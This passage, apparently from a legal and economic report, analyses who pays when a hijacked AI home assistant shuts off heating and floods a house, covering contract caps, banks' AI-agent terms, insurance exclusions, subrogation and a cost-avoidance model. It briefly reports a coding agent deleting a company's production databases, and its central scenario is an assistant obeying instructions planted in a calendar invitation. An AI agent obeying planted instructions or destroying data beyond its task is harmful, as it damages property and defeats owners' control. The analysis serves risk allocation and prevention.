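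If a court enforced a $200 cap on the platform's liability, the platform's share under several liability would fall from $20,000 to $200, and the owner would collect $20,200 in total. The cap would harm the owner much less under joint and several liability, because the owner could collect the $72,000 from the device maker, as long as the device maker had no valid cap of its own.

The arbitration clause is the term most likely to bind the owner. Federal law strongly favours such clauses, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the US Supreme Court upheld their use to ban class actions. Arbitration changes who decides the claim but not how much the company owes. An owner may find it worthwhile to arbitrate over an $80,000 flood, but hardly anyone would do so alone over a $90 fuel bill.

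Caps and disclaimers are less certain to be enforced, and the law is least settled for property damage. Under the Restatement on product liability, sellers of new products cannot contract out of claims for "harm to persons", but that rule does not cover property damage such as wet floors. Under an older, broader comment, disclaimers generally did not defeat consumers' strict liability claims. The commercial code that nearly every state has adopted presumes that limiting damages for personal injuries from consumer goods is unfair, but it does not extend that presumption to property damage. Many states enforce a clearly worded cap on claims for ordinary negligence but not gross negligence. A $200 cap would therefore very probably fail against someone with a broken leg, but it might hold against the owner of a ruined kitchen.

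These terms do not bind the neighbour, who never agreed to them. An insurer that sues in the owner's place normally has no better rights than the owner, so the terms could also bind the insurer.

### The banks' terms for AI agents

Banks have written terms specifically about customers' AI agents. Under J.P. Morgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (version of 18 March 2026), the bank will treat an agent's instructions "as if they were taken by you personally". The customer is responsible if the agent misunderstands an instruction, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it". The customer must also monitor the agent, and the bank has no obligation to investigate whether an instruction was valid.

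A hijacked assistant exceeds its authority in this sense, although the section doesn't cover a stranger planting instructions. Another clause makes the bank's own records of a customer's instructions binding unless they contain an obvious error. If a home platform copied both clauses, it could produce a log showing a command from the owner's account and argue that the contract settled the matter. Under the bank's agreement, however, the limits on liability don't remove any legal duty the bank has to act in good faith and with reasonable care, and an owner's lawyer would rely heavily on a similar clause. Either side can require arbitration, but customers can opt out within 60 days and use small claims courts.

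In October 2026 JPMorgan moved from assigning the risk to blocking outside agents. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that chief executive Jamie Dimon said letting in "just any outside agent" was too risky for clients and the bank. The bank now refuses outside agents it catches trying to log in with customers' credentials, so the clause matters mainly for those it doesn't detect. Citi imposed a similar ban. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America limited agents' access while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments they authorise.

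Wells Fargo also made customers responsible for their agents' mistakes from 24 November, and Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that several large American banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. By the end of that month, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America were all warning customers about liability, according to the headline of Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). The broker Robinhood also makes the user assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". But American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* adds that Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account, lets customers set hard spending limits and gives them a button that shuts the agent off. The limits make the clause easier to accept because customers can cap their losses in advance.

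Federal law normally limits how much a consumer can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, has pointed out that the limit may not apply when a customer has given an agent the means of access. The law is unsettled on whether a transfer counts as authorised when a stranger has hijacked the agent. Homeowners have no comparable federal limit on their losses when a hijacked agent damages their home.

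The banks' position is more reasonable than the same position would be for a home platform. JPMorgan didn't choose or supply the customer's agent, or encourage anyone to connect it, while an integration platform exists to make such connections and advertises them. A thermostat maker whose device simply accepts commands from an outside assistant is more like the bank, but the bank has shown that a company in that position can refuse the connection. A bank's clause also mostly divides a loss between the two parties who signed the contract, whereas a burst pipe can damage the flat of a downstairs neighbour who didn't sign it.

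### Why the terms fail in Europe

In the German version of the case, a $200 cap, a disclaimer or a clause deeming every command to be the owner's own would not reduce a valid claim for the pipes and floors. Article 15 of the directive requires member states to ensure that neither a contract nor national law limits or excludes a company's liability to the injured person. Separate EU rules on unfair consumer terms cover arbitration clauses, and a court would probably strike out one that forced a consumer to give up the right to sue.

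The directive doesn't protect the owner's claims for purely financial losses, such as a fuel bill. A contract term limiting liability for those losses would only have to satisfy ordinary national contract law and the rules on unfair terms.

### How companies pass the cost on

Companies can still move the loss among themselves after the owner has collected, mostly through an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover another's liability. Contribution divides a loss between wrongdoers, while an indemnity can shift all of it. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 required customers to indemnify it against outsiders' claims over the applications they built with its models. If the platform in the invented case had accepted a similar term, it would have to cover the provider's $7,200 as well as its own $36,000, for a total of $43,200. Many states enforce an indemnity for a party's own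 carelessness only if the clause clearly covers it, and the platform could object that this clause doesn't.

Such a promise protects the provider only if the platform can pay. If the platform is a start-up that goes bankrupt, the provider loses that protection. Under joint and several liability, the other two companies would then have to cover the platform's share, leaving the device maker with $57,600 and the provider with $14,400. Under several liability, the owner would lose the platform's $20,000 and collect only $20,000 from the others. A large provider therefore has good reason to ask whether the platforms that use its model carry insurance.

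The directive leaves these arrangements mostly to national law, but it lets small software firms bargain for protection. Suppose a thermostat manufacturer builds in control software from a firm with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover below €10 million. If the manufacturer waives its right of recourse in the contract, it can't later recover from that firm what it paid the owner. The owner can still sue either company. The waiver makes sense for a manufacturer that wants a cheap component and can afford to insure the finished thermostat, though it should test the component carefully before signing.

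An open-source licence works more like a disclaimer than a negotiated agreement. Home Assistant uses the Apache License 2.0, which supplies the software "as is" and excludes contributors' liability for damages unless the law requires it or they have accepted it in writing. OpenClaw's MIT licence is shorter but has much the same effect. Neither licence can take away the neighbour's rights. A company that sells a hub containing Apache-licensed code can offer customers a warranty, but only on its own behalf, and it must protect the contributors from claims that result from that warranty. If the company pays the owner $36,000 for a flaw in the volunteers' code, the licence leaves it with practically no one to recover the money from.

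## Which insurance policy pays

A home insurer can pay the owner of the flooded house within weeks, before a court divides the fault and without anyone proving a defect or carelessness. It can then take over the owner's claim against the companies. Whether it pays depends on the policy's wording, which differs a great deal between insurers.

### The standard American policy

Many American home policies follow *Homeowners 3* (2021), or HO-3, a standard form that the Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes for insurers to adopt or adapt. The HO-3 covers the building against every direct physical loss that it doesn't exclude, and the base form has no cyber exclusion. An insurer can add one through an endorsement (an amendment to the policy), so the owner has to read the endorsements too.

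The HO-3 does exclude damage from frozen pipes, including damage from the escaping water, unless the owner used "reasonable care" either to maintain heat in the building or to shut off the water and drain the system. In the invented case the owner left the heating on and the attacker switched it off. The condition is about the owner's effort, not the temperature the house reached, so the owner should meet it. The word "or" helps as well. In a lawsuit, the companies could blame the owner for leaving the main valve open, but the insurer can't refuse the claim for that reason if the owner took reasonable care over the heat. (ISO's form for owners of flats has much the same condition.)

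An insurer could still argue that the owner was careless to let an assistant control the boiler and then ignore an update. That argument might work if the update notice had mentioned the heating. Otherwise it seems weak, since many people buy a smart thermostat partly to look after an empty house. An owner who gets a low-temperature alert on their phone and does nothing is more likely to be denied coverage, because the HO-3 also excludes losses from failing to protect the property once the damage has begun.

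The HO-3 also covers vandalism to the building, unless the house has been vacant for more than 60 days in a row. "Vacant" usually means empty of furniture as well as people, so a house isn't vacant just because its owner is away on a trip in January. A stranger who freezes someone's pipes on purpose has arguably committed vandalism, so a careless owner can also argue that a malicious command caused the freezing that damaged the house. In many states, coverage depends on the predominant cause, which is often the one that set the others in motion. For war and some other exclusions, the HO-3 rules out this argument by excluding the loss regardless of what else contributed to it, but the freezing clause has no such wording.

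The insurer might also argue that the thermostat's lack of a minimum temperature is a design fault, which the form excludes. But the form covers any resulting damage that nothing else excludes, so this argument could save the insurer little more than the price of the thermostat.

The HO-3 protects belongings less than the building, covering them only against sixteen listed dangers. Freezing is one of them, with the same condition about heat. For a ruined sofa, the insurer pays what it was worth when it was damaged, not the price of a new one.

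If the assistant switches on an electric heater and the curtains catch fire, the HO-3 policy covers the house and its contents, whoever gave the command, unless the owner planned the fire. It also covers a theft after the assistant has unlocked the front door, because it doesn't require signs of a break-in. The owner must tell the police, and the policy pays no more than $2,000 for stolen jewelry and $300 for cash.

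### Two British policies

The home policy from the British insurer Hiscox (2026) has a narrow cyber exclusion. Hiscox won't pay for a digital device that a cyber attack directly damages, but it will pay for "any other damage" the attack causes, as long as the policy would otherwise cover it. The owner might have to buy a new thermostat, but the insurer would pay for damaged floors and ceilings. The definitions also avoid any dispute over whether a meeting invitation in plain English is malicious code, because a cyber attack includes any digital interference that disrupts a device's operation. A "hacker" can be an artificial intelligence as well as a person.

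Hiscox is stricter about long absences. If nobody has lived in the home for more than 60 days in a row between October and April, it covers frozen pipes only if the home is "constantly heated" to at least 10°C or the owner has drained the system. This condition depends on the actual temperature, so if a stranger switches off the heating while the owner is abroad for three months, the insurer could refuse the claim even though the owner left the thermostat set to 15°C.

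The August 2026 edition of Direct Line's *Your Home Insurance Policy Booklet* has a far broader exclusion. Under the heading "Computer viruses", it excludes any loss, damage or liability caused by a "cyber event", which it defines as a harmful, malicious or illegal act involving technology. The poisoned invitation easily fits that definition. The policy normally covers frost damage to pipes, so the owner would argue that frost caused the loss. But when a loss has two equally effective causes and the policy excludes one of them, English courts have generally let the insurer refuse to pay.

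Direct Line might pay anyway, because its adjuster may see only a frozen pipe. But an owner who has found the invitation can't keep quiet about it, since the insurer can reject a claim and cancel the policy if a customer tries to deceive it. Learning more about the attack therefore strengthens the owner's case against the companies but weakens the claim on this policy.

When the owner is away, Direct Line covers theft only if the thief used "force and violence" to get in or out. A thief who walks in through a door the assistant has unlocked uses neither. In *Dino Services v Prudential* (1989), the English Court of Appeal ruled against a business whose policy had a similar condition, because the thief had used stolen keys.

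*The Cost of Losing Your Cool* (Warring, Kraatz-Dunkel et al., 2026) notes that many property policies now exclude cyber losses, but that some of those still cover a resulting fire. Under such a clause, the insurer pays if a hacked heater burns down the kitchen but not if a hacked boiler lets the pipes freeze. LMA5400, a clause that London insurers have offered for commercial property since 2019, has a narrower exception. It covers a fire that follows a computer error but not one that follows a malicious act. A homeowner with similar wording would be covered for a fire after a faulty update, but not for a fire that an attacker started through the assistant. The clause in Direct Line's booklet makes no exception for fire.

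### The neighbour's $20,000

The liability part of the HO-3 covers the neighbour's $20,000 loss only as far as the owner is legally responsible for it. If a jury finds the owner 10% to blame, the insurer pays $2,000 under several liability and up to the full $20,000 under joint and several liability. If the owner did nothing wrong, the insurer pays for a lawyer to show that, and the neighbour receives nothing from the policy. The deductible, the first part of a loss that the customer pays, doesn't apply to liability claims.

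The HO-3 form excludes damage that an insured person expected or intended. The attacker intended the flood but isn't insured under this policy, so the exclusion doesn't apply. The form also pays up to $5,000 for damage to other people's property without a finding of fault. That would help the neighbour quickly, but it requires that an insured person caused the damage, and the insurer can argue that the attacker did.

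Neighbours will often do better to claim on their own policy. Their claim is for water damage from a burst pipe upstairs, and no one can accuse them of neglecting somebody else's boiler. Their insurer can then try to recover what it paid from the owner and the companies. An owner with Direct Line's policy who was partly at fault would have to pay personally, because the policy's cyber exclusion extends to liability.

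### Personal cyber cover and the war exclusions

The "personal cyber" cover that insurers sell as an optional extra mostly covers money and data, rather than damage to equipment such as a hacked boiler. Openly, an American home insurer, says in *Personal Cyber* that its cover pays up to $25,000 per policy term, after a $500 deductible, for losses such as identity theft, credit fraud and extortion. ValuePenguin's *What Is Personal Cyber Insurance?* described a State Farm version that cost $25 a year, with limits of $15,000 or more depending on the event. Some insurers will also pay a technician to clean and restore computers and smart devices. After the flood, that might cover resetting the assistant and the thermostat, a tiny part of an $80,000 bill. An owner whose home policy excludes cyber events could therefore buy the extra cover and still have to pay for the new floor.

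Rosanes (2026), in *Cyber-war exclusions spread through homeowners endorsements*, reports on the data company ZestyAI's analysis of insurers' filings with American regulators. Limits on these endorsements are growing, and some now reach $2 million. Prices date from 2018, though newer versions of the endorsements cost more. War exclusions are also spreading but differ by state, so customers with similar cover may have different protection.

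The HO-3 excludes war, including a "warlike act by a military force or military personnel". Newer clauses address hacking directly. Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents* quotes one from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that excludes a cyber operation if it is part of a war or has "a major detrimental impact" on a state's ability to provide an essential service. An attack that froze one house would not have that impact, but one that shut off the heating in a hundred thousand homes on the coldest night of the year might. Each owner would then lose their cover because the attacker had also hit so many other people.

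An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, which is difficult if the police never find the attacker. Older war clauses have also failed in court. In 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that the US government blamed on Russia's military, disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Its property insurers relied on a war exclusion, but in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them because the exclusion required some link to military action and Merck was an ordinary company that was infected through an accounting program. The newer clauses make that result much less likely.

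### The companies' own policies

Whoever wins a judgment against a small thermostat maker may collect little unless an insurer pays it. Businesses buy general liability insurance to cover injuries and property damage they cause to others. One part covers damage caused by products they have already sold, and a thermostat maker would expect that part to pay the $28,800 it could owe for the flood.

In January 2026 ISO made three exclusions for generative AI available to insurers (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for property damage "arising out of" generative AI, and CG 35 08 does the same for products liability cover. The third exclusion applies only to claims such as defamation.

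CG 35 08 could leave the thermostat maker without cover even though its thermostat contains no AI. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, and the command to switch off the heating came from a language model. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports a warning that the definitions don't distinguish a company's own AI tools from other firms' AI services. The maker can reasonably argue that the thermostat would have needed a minimum temperature just as much if a child with a phone had turned off the heating, and courts usually interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them.

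Software companies commonly buy technology errors and omissions cover, which pays when a customer loses money because the software failed, and cyber cover, which pays for the consequences of a hack. Both usually exclude physical damage because general liability insurance is supposed to cover it. If the platform's general liability policy contains ISO's AI exclusion, the platform may have no cover for the burst pipe under any of the three policies. Insurance Journal also describes a much wider exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which applies to any use or development of AI and is meant for errors and omissions policies, among others. That exclusion would leave very little cover for a platform that exists to connect AI assistants to boilers.

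Another difficulty is that most cyber policies are written on the assumption that someone has broken in. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that AI agents can cause a loss with access that a company deliberately gave them. Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production databases in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent used a valid key with too many permissions, and no outsider was involved. A hijacking is a more conventional case because a criminal is involved, but the assistant still used its own permission to control the heating. An insurer could accept that there was an attack and still dispute whether anyone gained unauthorised access.

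Leading cyber insurers are adding wording that expressly covers AI, while general liability insurers are moving to exclude it. Salangsang warns that the new cover often has a low limit, so a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Even if such a policy covered physical damage, a platform that owed $36,000 for each flooded home would reach the $500,000 limit at the fourteenth home.

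It is hard to tell how many companies have lost cover, because an insurer that files an exclusion with a regulator gains the option to use it but may not do so. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* found that people in the market were not often seeing the exclusions in American policies. Liability insurers are competing hard for customers, which makes it awkward to offer less cover. The association that drafts wording for the Lloyd's market had not written an AI exclusion, because no part of the market had asked for one.

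Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND read insurers' filings and found that most of the market has declared no position on AI losses (reported in Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings*). The analytics firm CyberCube expects such losses to affect several kinds of policy at once. It drew up a grid of six types of AI event and eleven types of policy, and left all 66 squares blank for insurers to mark as covered, unclear or excluded (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*).

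The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the worry is exaggerated. They argue that liability policies already cover AI without mentioning it, and that insurers will develop express AI cover much as they developed cyber insurance. They are probably right about a thermostat maker whose policy has no AI exclusion, because a flooded floor is property damage and coverage under a general liability policy doesn't ordinarily depend on the kind of software involved. Their argument is less reassuring for a company whose insurer adds the CG 35 08 exclusion at the next renewal.

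### How the supermarkets fell between two policies

In October 2026, hackers overheated refrigerators in French supermarkets, spoiling the food inside. Cyber policies typically exclude such physical losses. According to Claims Journal's *French Supermarkets' Cyber Insurance Unlikely to Cover Food Losses, Insurers Say* (2026), they may pay for an internal investigation or a public relations adviser, but not usually for the spoiled food. A store would then turn to its property policy, which may exclude losses from a cyber attack. Warring and colleagues conclude that cyber cover, property cover, both or neither might apply.

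Even a property policy without a cyber exclusion may not pay for the food. Insurers often cover spoiled stock only through an endorsement or as part of equipment breakdown cover, which can have its own cyber limits. Some stores reported fires. A store whose policy has the exception for fire might recover the cost of a burnt cabinet but not of the food that spoiled in the cabinet beside it, even though the attackers did the same thing to both cabinets. Under wording like LMA5400, the store would not recover the cost of the burnt cabinet either, because the fire followed a malicious act.

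Many of the controllers ran outdated software, which could give insurers another reason to resist paying. A business that buys cyber insurance often declares how quickly it installs critical updates, and after an attack the insurer can check whether it did so. Paul Gooch of the insurer Tokio Marine Kiln told Reuters that outdated software alone isn't usually enough to reject a claim. That seems sensible, since companies buy this insurance partly because they know they'll make mistakes.

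A business that knows about the gap can buy cover for it. The broker Aon has arranged policies with very high limits that include perishable stock, and energy and shipping companies already buy cyber cover for physical damage. A homeowner with a broad cyber exclusion and a personal cyber endorsement is in much the same position as the supermarkets. Homeowners who buy through a broker can ask about the gap, but the simplest solution is to find a home policy that doesn't exclude the damage.

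### How the insurer recovers its money

If the owner has an HO-3 policy with a $2,000 deductible and all $80,000 of the damage is to the building, the insurer pays $78,000. Through subrogation, it takes over the owner's right to claim that amount from whoever caused the flood, while the owner keeps the right to claim the other $2,000. An American insurer can require the owner to assign the claim to it. Hiscox and Direct Line can sue in the customer's name, and Direct Line may do so even before it has paid.

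The insurer's first job is to save the evidence. A plumber will normally cut out the burst section of pipe and throw it away, and an owner may reset the thermostat to get the heating working again. Either can ruin the case. The insurer needs the pipe, the thermostat, weather data for that night and the electronic records that trace the command back to the invitation. It should also let the companies' experts examine the pipe and thermostat before anyone takes them apart, because a judge may restrict evidence that the other side had no chance to test.

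An insurer also has to rule out ordinary causes, such as a power cut or a boiler that broke down by itself. Adjusters have had little reason to check someone's calendar after a pipe bursts, so an insurer that wants to bring these cases would have to start asking which assistant can control the heating. An insurer is better placed than a single owner to notice if thirty houses that froze on the same night all used the same platform.

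The insurer then decides whom to sue. It could pursue all three companies, which would require experts on language models as well as plumbing. For a claim of this size, it will often make more sense to sue only the thermostat maker, because it costs less to prove that the thermostat lacked a minimum temperature. The company may object that the insurer collected premiums to cover this risk. Kia and Hyundai made the same argument, and it failed at an early stage of their litigation.

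The company can also use any defence it had against the owner, including the ignored update and a $200 cap in its terms of service. The HO-3 allows policyholders to waive their rights against others in writing before a loss, so an owner who accepted those terms during installation hasn't broken the policy. If a court enforces the cap, it limits the insurer too. But if the platform offers a $500 voucher after the flood in return for dropping all claims, accepting it could destroy the insurer's case and put the $78,000 payment at risk.

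If the insurer wins, how much of the deductible the owner gets back depends partly on local law. Many American states have a "made whole" rule, under which the owner is paid first, although policies can sometimes change it. Others divide the recovery in proportion to each side's loss. Under English law, the owner is paid last, because the House of Lords held in *Napier v Hunter* (1993) that an owner who accepts a deductible agrees to bear the first part of the loss. The table applies these rules to the $72,000 that the companies would owe under joint and several liability and the $40,000 they would owe under several liability, before legal costs.

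| Rule | Owner's part of $72,000 | Insurer's part of $72,000 | Owner's part of $40,000 | Insurer's part of $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner first | $2,000 | $70,000 | $2,000 | $38,000 |
| In proportion | $1,800 | $70,200 | $1,000 | $39,000 |
| Insurer first | $0 | $72,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

### Britain's rule for self-driving cars

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the motor insurer must compensate anyone injured, including the car's user, and pay for most property damage, but not damage to the car itself. Nobody has to prove a defect or carelessness. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer.

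A similar law for homes would change little for an owner with an HO-3 policy, which already pays first. It would help the neighbour much more, because the owner's insurer would have to pay the $20,000 without anyone having to prove the owner was at fault. It would also override broad cyber exclusions, because the Act lets motor insurers limit this liability in only two situations, both involving software.

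One is an alteration that the policy forbids, and the other is a failure to install a safety-critical update, meaning one without which the car is unsafe to use. The policy can let the insurer refuse to pay an insured person who knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that the update was safety-critical, if skipping it directly caused the accident. The insurer must still pay outsiders, but the policy can let it recover that money from the person who skipped the update. Under the same rule, an owner in the flood case who ignored an update labelled "bug fixes and improvements" would keep their cover, but one who ignored "Install now: strangers can switch off your heating" could lose the $80,000 and have to repay the insurer for the neighbour's $20,000. This is a fairer test than asking whether the software was up to date, because it depends on what the company told its customer.

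The Act doesn't exclude hacked cars, but its original definition leaves some doubt about whether they're covered. Under that definition, a car is driving itself only if no individual is controlling it. A stranger who steers it from a laptop arguably is controlling it, while one who tricks its software with a false road sign probably isn't. A law about assistants would need to cover hijackings explicitly.

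The larger obstacle is that home insurance, unlike motor insurance, generally isn't legally required, although mortgage lenders usually insist on it. If an uninsured driver hits someone in Britain, a fund financed by motor insurers compensates the victim, but there is no such fund for the neighbours of an uninsured homeowner.

### When one flaw floods many homes

Insurers can price frozen-pipe claims that arrive at a steady rate. They worry more about accumulation, when one cause produces many claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers whose assistants control the heating and, as in the earlier example, attackers flood one home in 50,000 each year, at a cost of $100,000 per flood. The insurer should expect two floods a year, costing $200,000, or $2 per customer. If the floods are independent, the chance of more than ten in a year is about one in 120,000, so $1 million would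 cover the claims in almost any year.

Now suppose the floods happen together. Most years have none, but about once a century a single flaw lets attackers flood 200 homes in one night. The average is still two floods a year, at a cost of $2 per customer. In the bad year, however, the insurer owes $20 million, a hundred times what it collects annually for this risk. If the attack came once in a thousand years and hit 2,000 homes, the insurer would owe $200 million. It has to hold that money or buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and either raises the price of the policy.

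A hurricane can damage many insured houses at once, so home insurers avoid covering too many on the same coast. That doesn't work for an attack on a shared AI platform, whose customers may live in Minnesota, Maine and Bavaria. An insurer would need to know which platform each customer uses, and customers can switch with one download. An attacker could also wait for a hard frost, when plumbers are busy and repairs cost more.

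Salangsang cites an Aon executive who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one model harms many organisations, according to Claims Journal, and a few already have them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents, estimates an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. AIUC has an interest in making the risk look large, and nobody has the claims data to check the figure. The attack on hundreds of French supermarkets in one night is better evidence that a shared weakness in ordinary equipment can cause many physical losses at once.

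Accumulation also weakens subrogation. If one house floods, the platform's liability insurance can easily repay the home insurer. But if 2,000 houses flood, causing $200 million in losses, and the platform has $10 million of cover and few other assets, the home insurers and their customers would recover about 5% of their losses.

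## What each way of allocating the loss does to security

A platform that could pay for only 5% of the damage from a mass flood has little reason to spend money on preventing one. The rules on who pays therefore also affect how many floods happen.

Until the 1960s, the only economic question about accidents seemed to be how best to compensate victims, according to *The Costs of Accidents*, a reassessment of the law professor Guido Calabresi's book of the same name. Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase widened the question to include prevention and its cost. Calabresi's best-known suggestion was to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

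Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard mathematical version. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)h

and the best level of care, x*, is the one that makes this total smallest. (Hand's formula makes the same comparison for one precaution.) Under strict liability the company pays for its care and for any harm, so its own costs equal society's and it chooses x*. Under negligence it pays for the harm only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires exactly x*, the company spends x*, because spending less would expose it to a larger bill and spending more would gain it nothing. Both rules lead to the right amount of care, but under negligence the court has to work out x*, while under strict liability it only has to measure the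 harm.

Shavell notes that looking for a single cheapest cost avoider makes sense if either party could prevent the accident alone. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*, by Feldman and Frost, assumes that the accident can't happen if anyone takes the precaution. In the flood case, every precaution can fail, so it may be worth paying for more than one.

### A worked example

Suppose a flood costs $100,000, including the neighbour's share, and attackers flood one home in 1,000 each year. The expected loss is $100 per home per year. That is fifty times the risk in the earlier platform example, and the precautions cost more too. All the figures are invented, so the comparisons between the rules matter more than the dollar amounts.

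| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost per home | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Minimum temperature | $3 | 80% |
| Platform | Confirmation step | $10 | 60% |
| Model provider | Hardening the model against planted instructions | $15 | 50% |
| Owner | Regularly checking what the assistant has done | $40 | 20% |

A minimum temperature reduces the expected loss from $100 to $20. The effects of precautions multiply, so adding a confirmation step removes 60% of the remainder, leaving $8. The two precautions cost $13, which brings the total to $21, and no other combination is cheaper. Hardening the model as well would cost another $15 and save only $4.

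The next table shows what happens if each party considers only its own costs, the companies can't make deals with one another, and everyone can pay what they owe.

| Who bears the loss | Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | None | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Model provider | Hardening | $15 | $50 | $65 |
| Platform | Confirmation | $10 | $40 | $50 |
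| Device maker | Minimum temperature | $3 | $20 | $23 |
| The three companies, a third each | Minimum temperature | $3 | $20 | $23 |
| Any company that is negligent, otherwise the owner | Minimum temperature and confirmation | $13 | $8 | $21 |

The owner does nothing because checking costs $40 and saves $20. The New Republic reported that the computer security expert Dan Geer has argued that people should bear the costs of the insecure code they use. That could work when the user has an easy and effective precaution, such as turning off the water before a trip, but it works badly for hijacking itself. Lawfare's *Bad Code* argues that ordinary users are too careless about security for a country to rely on them to demand better software.

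If the loss is split equally three ways, a company receives only a third of the benefit of preventing it. Once the thermostat has a minimum temperature, a $10 confirmation step would save $12, but the platform won't add it because its share of the saving is only $4. Shavell shows that this problem arises generally when strict liability is divided among companies that act independently, because each will choose the right amount of care only if it faces the whole loss. An equal split still seems fair, and Schneier argued in *Information Security and Externalities* that liability shouldn't fall entirely on the software vendor, the attacker or the owner of the network.

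When each precaution is either installed or not, a very uneven split of the loss can still lead both companies to install theirs. The platform installs the confirmation step if it bears more than about 83% of the loss, and the device maker installs the minimum temperature if it bears more than about 9%. Assigning 85% to the platform and 15% to the device maker would therefore give the best total, $21. A jury dividing blame would probably not choose this split, because the device maker could prevent most of the damage for the least money.

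A negligence rule avoids the problem by making each company pay the whole remaining loss if it alone is careless. If the thermostat maker has done its part, the platform would expect to pay $20 if it left out confirmation, so it spends the $10 to include it. When both companies take care, neither is liable, and the owner or the owner's insurer pays the remaining $8.

### Subtracting the attacker's share

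This works only if a careless company pays the whole remaining loss. Under several liability, a jury may assign part of the fault to the attacker. If it assigns 60% to the attacker and 40% to the platform, the platform expects to pay $8 of the $20. The confirmation step costs more than that, so the platform leaves it out.

In the Indiana motel case, the jury assigned 97% of the fault to the killer and 2% to the motel's owner. If the thermostat maker and the platform each expected to bear 2%, neither would add a safeguard, and the total would return to $100. Even without a confirmation step, the thermostat maker would expect to owe only $2, less than the $3 cost of a minimum temperature.

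A safeguard against criminals is valuable because of the harm it prevents, so a company that isn't liable for that harm will undervalue the safeguard. Joint and several liability prevents this, as does section 14 of the Restatement on apportionment, which makes the careless company liable for the criminal's share as well as its own.

### If the companies can bargain

A company that bears the whole loss may pay the others to help prevent it. A solely liable thermostat maker that has installed a minimum temperature still expects to pay $20. A confirmation step would save it $12 and cost the platform $10, so both companies gain if the thermostat maker pays the platform $11 to add it. A solely liable model provider could gain much more from such deals, because they could reduce the total from $65 to $21. If bargaining were free, it wouldn't matter for security which of the three companies was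 liable. The same is true if one company fills all three technical roles, as Google does in some homes.

Bargaining costs money in practice. The thermostat maker's deal is worth only $2 a home, and legal fees for negotiating with dozens of platforms could easily use that up. A provider that sells access to its model is better placed because it already has a contract with every platform that uses the model. It could make confirmation a condition of access and require platforms to offer heating controls only for thermostats with a minimum temperature. Liability therefore does less harm when it falls on a party that would have to spend more than others to prevent the damage, if that party can dictate terms to the others.

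Each company may also not know what precautions the others have taken. A confirmation step saves $60 per home if the thermostat has no minimum temperature but only $12 if it has one, and the platform may not know which kind it is controlling. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent. If neither knows which of them could do so at lower cost, each one's care also reduces the other's expected liability, so both spend too little on prevention.

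Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa conclude that a fine for leaving out a required precaution works better than liability, because a company pays it whether or not an accident happens. In the worked example, a yearly fine per home of more than $3 for a missing minimum temperature and more than $10 for a missing confirmation step would produce the best result. These fines would also work even if nobody could trace a flood to an attack. But they describe an ideal regulator, and acknowledge that a real one might serve the industry's interests. A regulator also has to choose the right precautions, since fining model providers for not hardening their models could make them spend $15 to save $4.

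### If the courts make mistakes

A court could set the standard too low. If it doesn't require confirmation, the total rises by only $2, to $23. If it requires confirmation but not a minimum temperature, the total rises by $29, to $50. Courts therefore have much more reason to get the minimum temperature requirement right.

Setting the standard too high can also backfire. Suppose a court wrongly requires the provider to harden its model. With the other two precautions in place, hardening costs $15 and paying for the remaining floods costs $8, so the provider skips the hardening and pays for the floods. Shavell found more generally that a company facing a standard far above the best level of care will choose to be negligent.

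The mistake can then spread to the platform. If the provider is going to be negligent anyway, a platform that leaves out confirmation no longer bears the whole $20. If the jury assigns the platform 40% of the blame, it pays $8, which is less than the $10 confirmation would cost, so it leaves the step out.

Uncertainty about the standard, by contrast, tends to make companies take more care than they should, because they want to leave a margin for error. A platform might protect itself by asking the owner to confirm every change to every lamp, and the owner might then stop reading the requests.

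Many floods may never lead to a claim, because nobody traces them to an attack. If owners recover for only one flood in ten, the platform expects to pay $2 instead of $20 for leaving out confirmation, so it leaves the step out. A solely liable thermostat maker would still install a minimum temperature, because spending $3 would save it $8. It would do so as long as owners recovered for more than about one flood in 27.

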